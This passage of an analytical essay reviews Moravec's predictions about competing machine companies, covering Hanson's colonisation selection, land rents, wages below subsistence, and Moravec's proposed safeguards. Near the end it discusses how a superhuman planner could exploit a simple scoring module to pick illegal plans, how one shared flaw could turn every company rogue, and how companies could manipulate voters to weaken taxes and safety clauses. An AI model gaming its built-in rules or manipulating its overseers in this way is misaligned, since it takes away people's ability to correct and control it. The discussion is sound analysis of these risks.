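Moravec left open which constitutions would spread. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gave a definite answer for settlers racing between stars. He imagined "seeds" that land at "oases", typically stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first keeps it. He also assumed that colonists differ in their values and that colonies act independently over a very long time. Colonists at the frontier must then travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because slower ones fall behind.

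A colony must choose how long to grow before launching its seeds. Growing longer lets it launch more seeds but delays the launch. Let x be the distance from one landing to the next and T the time between them, so the average speed is x/T. If a colony launches N seeds and A seeds must set out for one to survive, it leaves G = N/A successors on average. Hanson's frontier colonists choose the highest x/T for which G is at least 1.

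In a stable frontier, G, the average number of successors each colony leaves, is exactly 1. If colonies left two successors each, some colony could launch a little earlier with fewer seeds, still leave more than one successor, and pull ahead. Its descendants would become the new frontier, and the process would repeat until no colony could launch earlier without leaving fewer than one successor on average. When the chance of destruction per unit of distance is constant, toughness is also a great advantage. A trillion ordinary seeds do no better than a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

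Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fell behind would still have their ancestors' preferences, and would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens, since such a wave might have passed the solar system and left it alone. But the model also shows how selection could lead settlers to use almost all their resources for expansion, even if the first settlers had wanted something else.

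Hanson recognised that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. He treated technology as fixed and mostly left property rights, and slower waves of settlers with other preferences, to later research. He also found that the colonists favoured by selection would not leave their home system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, observes that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives evolutionary pressure time to act, whereas settlement by long-range probes takes few generations. By the arithmetic above, a 2 per cent advantage per step will change almost nothing if probes cross between galaxies in only a handful of steps.

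The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, was more concerned with what selection would remove. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described two ways that a world of artificial minds and uploads (human minds copied into computers) could go wrong. In the first, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because the programs do it better, until perhaps no conscious being remains. In the second, conscious minds survive but work all the time, because art, play, love and conversation no longer help anyone compete. He called minds that still pursue such things eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing.

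Suppose 99 per cent of minds spend a fifth of their surplus on music and friendship, so they grow by 8 per cent a round instead of 10, and the other 1 per cent spend nothing on such things. After 250 rounds, the 1 per cent will have half of everything without attacking anyone. Bostrom allowed that wasteful pastimes might survive as displays, since an animal or a person can show fitness by wasting resources. But a computer program might prove its abilities with less waste, for example by letting an auditor inspect it.

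Assadi gives farming as a historical case in which competition spread a way of life that most people probably would not have chosen. Farming fed more people from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over land, but early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. No one decided that humanity should farm, and with Stone Age technology no one could have stopped it. The case is good evidence that selection can make lives worse for a long time. It also shows that the losses need not be permanent, since farming societies eventually became much richer than any foragers.

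### Whether selection must end badly

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, able to prevent competition that threatens it. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship or a single dominant machine. Bostrom (2006) notes in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He recommends a good one because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

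A singleton could counter selection with a tax, without banning competition. In the example above, taxing the fast lineage about 1.8 per cent of its resources each round would slow its growth to that of its rivals, and the shares would stop changing. The singleton could spend the proceeds on whatever the rivals valued. This suggests that selection is easy to counter as long as the authority can still collect the tax.

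It may be hard to keep that authority in space. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in March 1998 that other colonists could catch those who jumped ahead to claim oases illegally. Hanson replied that honest settlers would travel below the maximum possible speed, so the resources needed to catch the cheats would rise roughly exponentially with the distance they had gained. A singleton would therefore have to control the launches or be present in every probe. Machines might manage the second. Assadi argues that artificial minds could preserve complicated values indefinitely by correcting copying errors, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

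Hanson himself later made the outcome depend on coordination. Hanson (2008) contrasted descendants who would rapaciously use up their environment with others who would aim to disturb it as little as possible, and wrote that the mix depends on how strongly people coordinate "during a crucial era". This seems right, and it leaves a gap in Moravec's argument. Moravec showed why independent Exes would compete, but he gave little reason to think that they must remain independent. His anti-trust rules for companies on Earth would help to keep them independent, which works somewhat against the rules if their aim is to limit selection.

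Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, doubted that competition favours bad values, even without a single power in control of the world. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argued that anyone who cares about the long-term future has reasons to survive and gather resources, whatever they want the resources for. On this argument, someone who wants a universe full of happy people will expand first, so that a rival doesn't take everything, and use the resources to make people happy later.

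Christiano argued that natural selection has favoured selfish drives in animals because animals cannot plan far ahead. An animal pursues food and offspring only if it wants them for their own sake. Children also inherit their parents' values very imperfectly, so a far-sighted human cannot pass on a plan for the universe. Machines might have neither limitation. He therefore expected selection among machines to favour patience instead of selfishness, much as patient investors eventually own more than impatient ones.

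The argument applies to Hanson's race as well. If the instructions to build something worthwhile after settlement took up a billionth of a probe's data and slowed it by a trillionth, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a rival without them after 10 billion light-years. Chance variation in the distances between stars would matter far more. Cosmic expansion also puts all but a limited region of the universe out of reach, so the race ends before such a small handicap can decide it. The settlers can use resources as fast as their rivals until no more oases are within reach, and then stop.

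This is a strong objection to the claim that expansion selects for indifference. But it also supports Moravec's claim that expanding machines would prevail, because it implies that machines with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to expand. It applies only to machines that can plan and whose values do not drift. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that such machines might be less efficient than competitors with cruder minds, and might not survive unless they were already in charge. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, which he had not addressed, but he thought people would more likely than not handle it.

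People with bad aims can also be patient. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses the replicator equation to examine Christiano's argument. In one simulation, people with long-term aims that Christiano would share begin as 1 per cent of the population, and fanatics, who also care about the distant future, begin as 0.2 per cent. Both groups spread faster than the short-sighted majority, but the fanatics spread 20 per cent faster than the first group. The first group rises to just over a fifth of the population and then declines, while the fanatics keep growing.

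Crawford doubted that fanatics would have a lasting advantage. He found it equally implausible that the better-intentioned group would always spread faster than every kind of fanatic, since some fanatical movements have grown very quickly in times of fear. He concluded that nobody should be confident either way. That is reasonable for human movements, and perhaps more so for machines, whose starting values will depend on who builds them.

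Saving resources to spend later also works only if the saver can keep them. An Ex that finishes expanding and begins to spend on music is in the same position as the slow lineage in the arithmetic. If neighbours can easily seize its territory, it has to keep spending on weapons and may never get to enjoy its values.

Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a defensive advantage strong enough for local authorities to ignore their rivals and live as they liked. If competition is sure to decide the future when all three are absent, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three are absent. Someone who gave each condition an even chance, given that the ones before it had failed, would have to accept a chance of at least one in eight. Assadi does not argue for a particular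 number, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will exist.

In Moravec's account of the Exes, neighbours eat those who fall behind, which assumes that attackers usually win. This may be wrong between stars. An attacker has to move an army across light-years, while the defender already has a star's worth of energy and can see the attack coming unless it travels at nearly the speed of light. A defender that is about to lose can also destroy much of what the attacker came for.

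Even a large defensive advantage may only delay the result. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win, and the two start equal and grow by 10 and 8 per cent a round. The attacker reaches that ratio after 60 rounds. If it needs a thousand times the defender's resources, it must wait about 376 rounds. Each tenfold increase in the required ratio adds about 125 rounds, so no fixed ratio protects a defender indefinitely against a rival that keeps growing faster.

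The defender is safe if the attacker runs out of room before outgrowing it by the necessary ratio. Two lineages that have each filled half of a galaxy can outgrow each other only by conquest or by using their matter more efficiently, so a modest defensive advantage might hold the border indefinitely. Defence is much less promising inside a single solar system, where distances are short and a fast-growing neighbour can still find unused asteroids. In Moravec's scenario, most of the early competition takes place within our solar system, with Earth in the middle of it.

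## Whether superior competitors would displace people

Moravec's Exes compete with one another, and people are involved only because they need the same resources. In a short passage of *Robot*, Moravec argued that people would lose. Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. It makes a claim about biology and a claim about prices. The biological claim is that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. Moravec's example was South America, where marsupials (mammals such as opossums, which bear tiny young and often raise them in a pouch) lived in isolation until a land bridge formed to North America. In his telling, placental mammals, which carry their young for longer, then came south and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

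Moravec argued that superior robots would displace people in a completely free market, one without government. Robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space, and "incidentally" drive the prices of all three beyond what people could pay. He thought that taxes could protect people for a while.

Moravec seems to have added the marsupial comparison late. In *Mind Children*, he had already predicted that human DNA would lose "the evolutionary race to a new kind of competition". But the comparison is in neither the 1993 essay nor the talk he wrote in May 1994, and *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) repeated the talk's economics without it. As far as one can tell, it first appeared in print in *Robot* in 1998. It may be a few years older, because Easton (1997) recalled in *Moravec's Mind Age* that Moravec had sent him a draft book called *Mind Age* a couple of years earlier, which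 the publisher Bantam then cancelled.

### The mammals of South America

By the dating most researchers still prefer, Moravec was right that sea separated the two continents ten million years ago. Aaron O'Dea and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the Isthmus of Panama was complete by about 2.8 million years ago, though Camilo Montes and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the seaway closed at least ten million years before that.

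But marsupials had shared South America with placental mammals for some 60 million years before the land bridge formed. These placentals included the ancestors of sloths, armadillos and anteaters, and several groups of hoofed animals found nowhere else, some built rather like camels or rhinoceroses. Rodents and monkeys arrived from Africa more than 30 million years ago, probably on floating vegetation. Moravec mentions pouched equivalents of deer, but South America's deer-like animals were placentals.

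Moravec's pouched tiger is closer to the truth. The sparassodonts, extinct relatives of the marsupials, were South America's main mammalian predators, and one of them, *Thylacosmilus*, had sabre teeth. In 2013, Francisco Prevosti, Analía Forasiepi and Natalia Zimicz tested whether northern cats and dogs had outcompeted them by comparing when each group lived, how large its members were and what they ate. The sparassodonts had been declining since the Miocene, long before the land bridge formed, and the last of them died out about three million years ago. The northern carnivores that had arrived by then were mostly relatives of raccoons, which ate a mixed diet. Big cats and bears arrived after the large native mammalian predators had died out. In 2022, Prevosti and two other colleagues modelled the extinction statistically and attributed it to several causes acting together.

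Northern mammals did do better overall, which is the part of Moravec's story that holds up best. In a 1982 count of fossils, Larry Marshall and colleagues found that the number of families of land mammals in South America rose from 32 before the interchange to 39 after it began, then fell back to 35. At first, 24 northern genera (groups of closely related species) went south and 12 southern genera went north, about what the sizes of the two faunas would predict. The imbalance came later, when the northern immigrants split into many new genera. About half of South America's present genera of land mammals have northern ancestors, while only about a fifth of North America's have southern ones.

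Juan Carrillo and colleagues argued in 2020 that the imbalance arose mainly because South American mammals died out at a higher rate, leaving fewer lineages that could go north. It is less clear why they died out. Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning proposed in 2016 that southern species were easier prey because they had evolved among less efficient predators. The climate was also becoming cooler and drier. Nobody has yet separated the effects of competition, predation and climate with much confidence.

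The extinction of South America's native mammals took millions of years, whatever its causes. *Toxodon*, a native hoofed placental about the size of a rhinoceros, lived alongside the northern immigrants until roughly 12,000 years ago. Moravec's figure of a few thousand years is too short by a factor of several hundred.

Marsupials in the strict sense survived fairly well. Animal Diversity Web, a University of Michigan reference site, counts about 70 species in Central and South America, and newer lists have more than 100. The Virginia opossum spread north, and its range now reaches Canada. The native hoofed placentals disappeared entirely. Moravec was repeating a common belief, since course notes such as *Marsupials* also state that northern placentals wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials.

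He credited the placentals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, but these were not advantages in every environment. According to PBS's *Evolution Down Under*, marsupials flourished on Australia's poor soils because they use less energy at rest than placentals of the same size. The placentals' lead in relative brain size owes a great deal to one unusual group, the primates, according to *Discover*.

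### When competition eliminates a species

If "superior" only means "the species that survived", Moravec's rule is true by definition. To be informative, it needs a way to identify the better competitor in advance. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause made some progress towards this in 1934, when he grew species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes with a shared food supply. *P. aurelia* eliminated *P. caudatum*, but *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which fed mostly at the bottom of the tube while *P. caudatum* fed higher up.

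The American ecologist David Tilman later turned this into a rule that can be stated in one line. Every species has a level of the scarce resource, written R*, at which its births just replace its deaths:

R* = m · k / (r − m)

Here r is the fastest rate at which the species can grow, k is the resource level at which it grows at half that rate, and m is its death rate. The species with the lowest R* keeps multiplying until the resource falls below the level the others need, and they die out. Suppose two species both have r = 1 and k = 1, but the first loses half its members in each period and the second loses a quarter. Their R* values are 1 and 0.33, so the second species displaces the first, even though both have the same maximum growth rate.

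The rule supports Moravec's argument better than the marsupial example does. A person dies within weeks without food, whereas an idle robot can wait in storage for years, so the robot's m is close to zero. But the rule holds only if the same resource limits both species. Tilman found that two species can coexist if each is limited by a different resource, as Gause's species were.

Outside the laboratory, introduced species seldom wipe out native ones by competition alone. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in 2008 that about 2,000 foreign plant species had established themselves in New Zealand, roughly doubling its flora, while only three native plants had died out. They acknowledged that more extinctions might follow. Introduced predators have been much more destructive. Rats, cats and stoats have wiped out many of New Zealand's native bird species.

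Moravec added that humans have affected countless species in the same way, which is better evidence than the marsupial example. South America lost more than four-fifths of its genera of very large mammals around the time people arrived, although researchers disagree about how much hunting and a changing climate each contributed. A far more capable newcomer can be ruinous for the species already there. But the clearest cases involve killing or clearing whole habitats, so they only weakly support the idea that people would lose out to peaceful competitors.

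### Two accounts of prices

Working horses are a closer parallel to Moravec's second claim than any wild animal. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Nobody set out to get rid of them. Tractors could do the same work for less than it cost to keep a horse, so farmers stopped breeding horses and used the land that had grown their feed for other things. The horses could not prevent this because they owned nothing and could not buy their own feed, so whether people would be displaced in the same way depends heavily on what they own.

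Moravec gave two accounts of what would happen to prices that seem contradictory. In the 1994 talk, robots take over farming and manufacturing while people move into entertaining one another. The entertainers depend on customers who earn their money in the primary industries, and as those customers lose their jobs, money stops coming back to the entertainers. Prices of food and goods then "plummet". At the extreme, Moravec wrote, robots would fill warehouses with essentials that nobody could buy. In *Robot*, the prices of matter, energy and space rise.

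Both can be true, because they concern different prices. Automation removes the cost of labour from bread, so the price of a loaf falls towards the cost of the land, energy and materials needed to make it. If machines compete for that land and energy for other uses, that minimum cost rises.

The two accounts disagree mainly about whether machines are customers. In the talk, robots do not engage in "frivolous consumption" and the companies depend on human buyers, so a company would gain little from taking its customers' land, because that would ruin its own market. In *Robot*, the companies want resources because they are competing with one another. This argument works only if machine industries sell mainly to each other, with mines supplying factories, factories supplying power plants, and power plants supplying the mines.

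Firms already sell a great deal to other firms, but the chain of sales ends with a household or government that wants the final product. It could end elsewhere only if there were owners, human or machine, who preferred growth to consumption. Selection could produce such owners, since those who reinvest everything outgrow those who do not. But selection would take time, and companies would have to be free to keep their profits.

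Moravec offered a precedent in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, a Stanford debate in April 2000. In the late 1980s, Japanese competition was hurting older American industries, and the slogan was "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". He said that the old-style industries went away. This is a good example of competition between firms. Many of the workers suffered, but they did not go away, because they could find other jobs or live on other income.

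### The rent of one hectare

A single hectare of cropland illustrates the price mechanism. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the world's cropland feeds about six people per hectare, and could feed about ten if people ate all the crops instead of using some for animal feed and fuel. Ten people who each eat 2,400 kilocalories a day take in about 1.2 kilowatts in total. That is equivalent to about 2.6 tonnes of wheat a year, worth about $570 at $220 a tonne.

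Solar panels collect far more. Panels that covered a whole sunny hectare and converted 20 per cent of the light would average about 400 kilowatts. Real solar farms leave gaps between rows, and Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger's 2022 survey of American ones implies an average of around 120 kilowatts per hectare.

The firm can't spend all its output on rent, because it has to pay for its panels first. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new solar farms at about 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Suppose the power is worth 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to the firm, whether it sells the power or uses it.

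| Use of one hectare | Average power | Yearly sales | Most the user could pay in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat for ten people | 1.2 kW of food | $570 | Less than $570 |
| Solar farm at today's cost | 120 kW | $52,600 | $7,400 |
| Solar farm at half today's cost | 120 kW | $52,600 | $30,000 |
| Full cover at half today's cost | 400 kW | $175,000 | $100,000 |

The solar firm can therefore already bid about thirteen times as much for the land as the wheat farmer. If robots halved the cost of panels, ten people would each have to pay $3,000 a year, for the land alone, to keep the hectare under wheat. Most Americans could afford that. The first people priced out would be the roughly 800 million who live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year.

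This has not happened because there is plenty of land for panels. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Today's solar farms could supply all of it from about 170 million hectares, an area roughly a tenth the size of the world's cropland, and much of that area could be desert. So the solar firm does not need to bid for wheat fields, and pays only a little more than the price of the worst land it can use.

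That reassurance holds only until the demand for energy becomes very large. Solar farms on all 13 billion hectares of land outside Antarctica and Greenland would produce about 78 times what the world uses now. If machines increased energy use by 10 per cent a year, they would reach this limit in 46 years, or in a little over six if they doubled it every year. The prediction in *Robot* therefore depends on very fast and prolonged growth on Earth. If most of the machines' growth took place in space, as Moravec expected, the pressure on Earth's land would be weaker.

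People could also stop depending on fields. Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated in 2021 that microbes fed with solar power could produce more than ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop, and at least twice as many calories. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as food energy, a solar farm averaging 120 kilowatts could feed about 100 people instead of ten. Each person's food would take about 28 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.40, plus the cost of the equipment, so the cost of staying alive would depend on the price of energy.

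### Workers, shareholders and landowners

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec described two stages, in which robots would first displace people from essential roles and could then "rather quickly" displace them from existence. Income connects the two stages. Someone who loses a job but owns the hectare in the example receives the solar firm's $30,000 and can buy food from anywhere, while someone who has only wages to live on gets none of that money.

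This also means that people would cause much of the displacement. The landowner lets the field to the highest bidder, and the tenant farmer and the people who ate the wheat are worse off. If everyone owned a fair share of the land, people could refuse to deal with the machines and keep farming for each other much as they do now. The machines could make them poorer only by taking land or energy they already had. But ownership is very unequal. The *World Inequality Report* of 2022 estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned 2 per cent of all wealth, and the richest tenth owned 76 per cent.

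Shareholders in profitable robot companies would do well at first. In the 1994 talk, Moravec expected business owners to keep profiting until everyone else voted to change the system. By the time of the book, he was less sure that owners could last. According to the 1999 review in The Globe and Mail, he predicted that capitalism would end within a century because companies that "squander resources" on paying their owners would lose to those that did not.

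Owners who draw an income lose share, but this need not ruin them. Suppose a family's shares return 10 per cent a year, and food takes 2 per cent of its wealth in the first year. If food prices stay the same, the family keeps getting richer. But if land rents keep pace with the machine economy and push food prices up by 10 per cent a year, the family must sell 2 per cent of its original holding each year to buy food, and has nothing left after fifty years.

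This is the worst case for shareholders, and it assumes that food has to come from scarce land. Anyone who owned enough land to live on would be safe from it as long as the law protected their title.

### Comparative advantage

In 1995 Moravec told Charles Platt, who wrote up the interview in *Superhumanism*, that by around 2040 there would be "no job that people can do better than robots". Many economists would reply that people could still have jobs, because employment depends on comparative advantage, the ability to do something while giving up less of other things than a competitor would.

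Suppose that in an hour a robot can assemble 20 solar panels or cook 10 meals, and a person can assemble one panel or cook 5 meals. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 2 panels for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a panel. The person and the robot's owner both gain if the person cooks, the robot assembles, and they trade. If they trade one panel for each meal, the person gets 5 panels for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gets 20 meals for an hour of the robot's work instead of 10.

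Noah Smith, an American economics writer, applied this to AI in March 2024, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argued that computing power will always be limited and that people will put it to its most valuable uses. An AI might be a better doctor than any human, but if the same chips can earn more doing something else, it will be more profitable to leave some medical work to humans. As AI becomes more valuable, using it for ordinary work costs more, so wages for people who do that work could be high.

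Smith's argument holds, as he acknowledged, only if the resource that limits AI is one people do not also need, such as chips. If machines and people compete for the same scarce resource, such as energy, the machines' owners may outbid people for it. Smith thought governments could reserve enough for people if that happened. But people and machines both need matter, energy and space, the resources in Moravec's passage, so Smith's reply is weakest against Moravec's version of the argument.

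People's wages also depend on how long robots stay scarce. In the example, the person cooks half as many meals an hour as the robot does, so nobody will pay the person more for an hour's work than it costs to rent a robot for half an hour. That rent may be high while robots are scarce and other work for them is valuable. Once robots can build more robots, competition pushes the rent down towards the cost of making and running one.

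Suppose a robot costs $20,000, works for 20,000 hours and uses half a kilowatt. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, each hour of its work costs about $1.03, so the cook can earn at most 51 cents an hour, or $4.10 for an eight-hour day. That is enough to pay for the $1.40 of electricity needed for the microbial diet. If the robot's price falls to $2,000, the cook still has a comparative advantage in cooking and could still find work, but would earn at most 50 cents a day, which is too little to live on.

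### Wages below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett made the same point in January 2025 in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Comparative advantage means that people and machines can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. Barnett assumed that AI could do any work a human can and that the number of these AI workers could grow faster than the supply of factories, land and other things they work with.

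A standard textbook formula gives a rough size for the effect. If output is A · L^0.6 · K^0.4, where L is all labour, human and machine, K is everything labour works with, and A is the level of technology, then the wage is proportional to A · (K/L)^0.4. Suppose machines increase L a thousandfold while K grows tenfold. If A stays the same, the wage falls to about 16 per cent of its old level. Better technology would have to raise A more than sixfold to keep the wage from falling.

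Barnett recognised that better technology might help human workers, as it has for two centuries. He doubted that it would do so indefinitely, because some resources are fixed and people may be unable to use the newest methods as well as machines can. He also distinguished wages from welfare, since people might live comfortably on investments or public support. His argument about the long-run direction of wages is persuasive. The timing is much less certain, because it depends on whether the same robots could expand the capital stock as fast as the labour supply.

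Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 book chapter. In their model, machines do the work of people and the economy also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. As the machines multiply, the fixed resource becomes more valuable and its owners gain, while workers lose unless somebody compensates them. They also speculated about machines of superhuman intelligence and warned of a "Malthusian destiny", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. In this scenario, which is essentially the passage in *Robot* restated in economic terms, the machines are the growing population, and they raise the price of land and energy until human workers cannot afford to live.

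Models with different assumptions reach less severe results. In their 2015 working paper *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda modelled successive generations who work when young and live on their savings when old. In their model, better robots raise output but lower the wages of the young, who then save less and leave the next generation with less capital. Whether later generations are worse off depends on how much people save and how easily buyers switch from human-made to robot-made goods. Large improvements in robots can leave everyone better off in the long run even where small ones make them poorer.

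In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh ranked human tasks by complexity and let machines take over more complex ones over time. If the tasks people can do have no limit in complexity, and enough of them are very complex, people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may fall before then if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh also found that a scarce resource in fixed supply could deepen the fall. The question for Moravec's argument is then whether human abilities have a ceiling that machines can reach. He assumed they do, and anybody who accepts his estimate of the brain's computing power will probably agree.

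In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumed the ceiling and asked what happens to wages as computing power grows. He concluded that they settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which generalizes the cap on the cook's pay. Wages fall towards zero as a share of the economy, but workers need not become poor, because the economy is growing and the computing power that could replace them may remain valuable.

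Restrepo's workers can support themselves as long as the computing power needed to replace one person is worth more than that person's food and shelter. If the human brain is about as efficient as a computer can be, replacing it will remain expensive. If machines can do the same work with far less energy than the 28 kilowatt-hours a day in the microbial diet, people without other income will eventually be unable to afford food and shelter. Becoming software might not solve the problem. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) expected a human mind in a computer to pay extra to simulate a body and a familiar world, and to move among the native programs like a deep-sea diver among acrobatic dolphins.

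In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can fully replace workers, wages will no longer spread income around, and wealth will concentrate among the owners of capital who start with the most and save the most. This would again be selection for reinvestment, this time among human families. They proposed a progressive tax on capital, which they argued would have to be global because capital would otherwise move to wherever the tax was lowest.

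## Taxes, built-in laws and exile to space as protection for people

Moravec proposed taxing machine capital three decades before Trammell and Patel did, though he wanted local communities to levy the tax rather than the whole world. The tax was one of several protections he thought would keep people comfortable on Earth well past 2050. He also wanted to deny robots the vote, write the law into the motives of robot companies, make law-abiding companies suppress outlaws, break up companies that grew too large, and send anyone who chose to become a robot into space.

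### A pension from birth

In the 1993 essay, Moravec began with the industrial revolution, when factories ruined millions of home workers and political changes slowly spread the gains. Shorter working hours were a large part of the remedy, because employers then needed more workers and had to pay them better. He did not think this would work again, because robots would do so much that the average working day would have to fall almost to zero to keep everyone in a job.

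Moravec proposed adapting American social security. The system passes money from current workers to current pensioners, although its founders presented it as a fund that saved workers' wages for their retirement. He expected the government to top it up from general taxes when the baby boomers retired. If the extra money came from taxes on robot companies, and the government kept lowering the retirement age, the system would eventually support everyone from birth.

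He also mentioned an alternative from James Albus, who headed the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s Albus suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Shareholders can lose this income by selling their stock, while pensioners have no stock to sell but depend on the government's continued ability to collect the tax.

Moravec expected taxes to be a robot company's biggest expense and human customers its main source of income. If a community has 10,000 people who each receive a pension of $50,000, have no other income and save nothing, the companies take in $500 million from them and must pay $500 million in tax to fund the pensions. As a group, the companies are giving their goods away. A company whose sales exceed its share of the tax gains while the others lose, so the money only determines which companies survive.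 A company that could support itself without human customers would lose little by leaving, so the plan relies on companies wanting to stay.

### Laws inside the companies

Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, which he called "one of the very few advantages humans retain". Human voters would therefore keep control over taxes and the law. He had few qualms about keeping superior machines in permanent service, because engineers could build a robot to enjoy it. He compared such robots to the worker castes of social insects.

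Moravec wanted the law built into the companies themselves. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots with three built-in rules: do not harm people, obey them unless that would cause harm, and protect yourself unless that conflicts with the first two. Moravec's version would be far longer, perhaps the whole of corporate law with human rights included, and would use weights to settle conflicts between rules. Powerful reasoning and simulation modules would plan a company's actions, and much simpler modules would score how desirable each outcome was. The law would be part of the scoring, so a company would not want to cheat.

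He conceded that companies might find "creative interpretations" of the law, and that people would need a period of tuning to correct them. The division between a clever planner and a simple scoring module makes this problem worse than he suggested. Suppose the module deducts 500 points multiplied by its estimate of the chance of a breach. An illegal plan worth 100 points then beats a legal one worth 60 whenever that estimate is below 8 per cent. A superhuman planner could search millions of plans, and those the module misjudged would tend to score highest.

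To deal with rogue companies, Moravec proposed adding "police" clauses to the built-in law. Law-abiding companies would act together against an outlaw by refusing to deal with it or, if necessary, by force. The anti-trust rules would ensure there were always many independent companies to do the policing.

This works if companies go wrong independently. If each of 1,000 companies had an independent 1 per cent chance of turning rogue, about 10 would do so, and the other 990 or so could police them. But Moravec wanted all the companies to have much the same built-in laws. A flaw in a shared clause could affect all 1,000 at once, and splitting a company would leave the flaw in both halves.

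### Exile with a severance payment

The last protection dealt with people who wanted to become machines. Corporate law would not bind humans, so someone who became a robot with no limit on its growth might be very dangerous. Moravec thought a ban would drive the practice underground and lead to ugly confrontations. As a compromise, he would let people improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits.

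Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal status as a human, and with it the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a home there. Moravec thought voters might also let an emigrant leave behind a copy, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

### Companies that move and customers who vote

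Moravec expected large countries to matter less once local robots could supply every human need. People would return to a comfortable kind of tribalism, and tribes would tax companies that operated globally and share out the revenue. Tribes that taxed too heavily would drive their companies away and lose that revenue. He compared them to past tribes that overburdened their ecology, and expected them to learn to ask for less.

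How much less depends on how easily companies can move. Suppose a tribe loses k per cent of its companies for every percentage point by which its tax rate, t, exceeds its neighbours' rate, s. Its revenue, as a share of what its companies would earn at equal rates, is then:

R = t · (1 − k(t − s))

If every tribe sets the tax rate that raises the most money given its neighbours' rates, they all end up at 1/k, which is 50 per cent when k is 2 and 5 per cent when k is 20. Robot companies would probably be very mobile, because they would have no staff to move and, as Moravec noted, would not need a trained population nearby. Poorer countries could attract them with sites, raw materials and lower taxes.

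Governments' experience with mobile companies supports part of his worry. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman calculated that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018. They estimated that multinationals moved about 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. But rich countries still collect at least as large a share of national income from companies as they did in the 1980s, partly because profits have grown. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main rules.

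Governments are much better at taxing things that cannot move. Norway takes 78 per cent of the profits from its oil fields, and companies still drill there. A tribe could charge robot companies for land and minerals, or tax goods where people buy them. A company could escape only by giving up the site or the customers. This makes Moravec's tax more workable than he suggested, as long as the companies still need something on Earth.

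The second weakness is that customers can be manipulated. Moravec wrote that companies would keep selling by building ever more accurate models of human psychology and steering people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He told Platt that a fourth-generation household robot would explain why something its owner wanted to do was a bad idea, "because it loves you".

These customers are also the voters who set the taxes and adjust the built-in laws. A company could legally persuade them that the taxes were too high or a safety clause too strict. Legislators could forbid political persuasion, but if people consulted a robot about everything, its political and ordinary advice would be hard to tell apart.

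### Superintelligent wildlife

Charles Platt, a science fiction writer, visited Moravec for *Wired* in 1995 and asked whether companies programmed to compete would exploit loopholes, steal from one another and cheat on their taxes. Moravec admitted that a malfunction could always produce a rogue company, and described the police and anti-trust clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable.

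"It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing the companies' laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He had been much more confident in the 1993 essay, where he expected properly adjusted laws to produce "extraordinarily trustworthy entities". His answer also fits poorly with his later remark in the same interview that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", which suggests that they had little control over the outcome.

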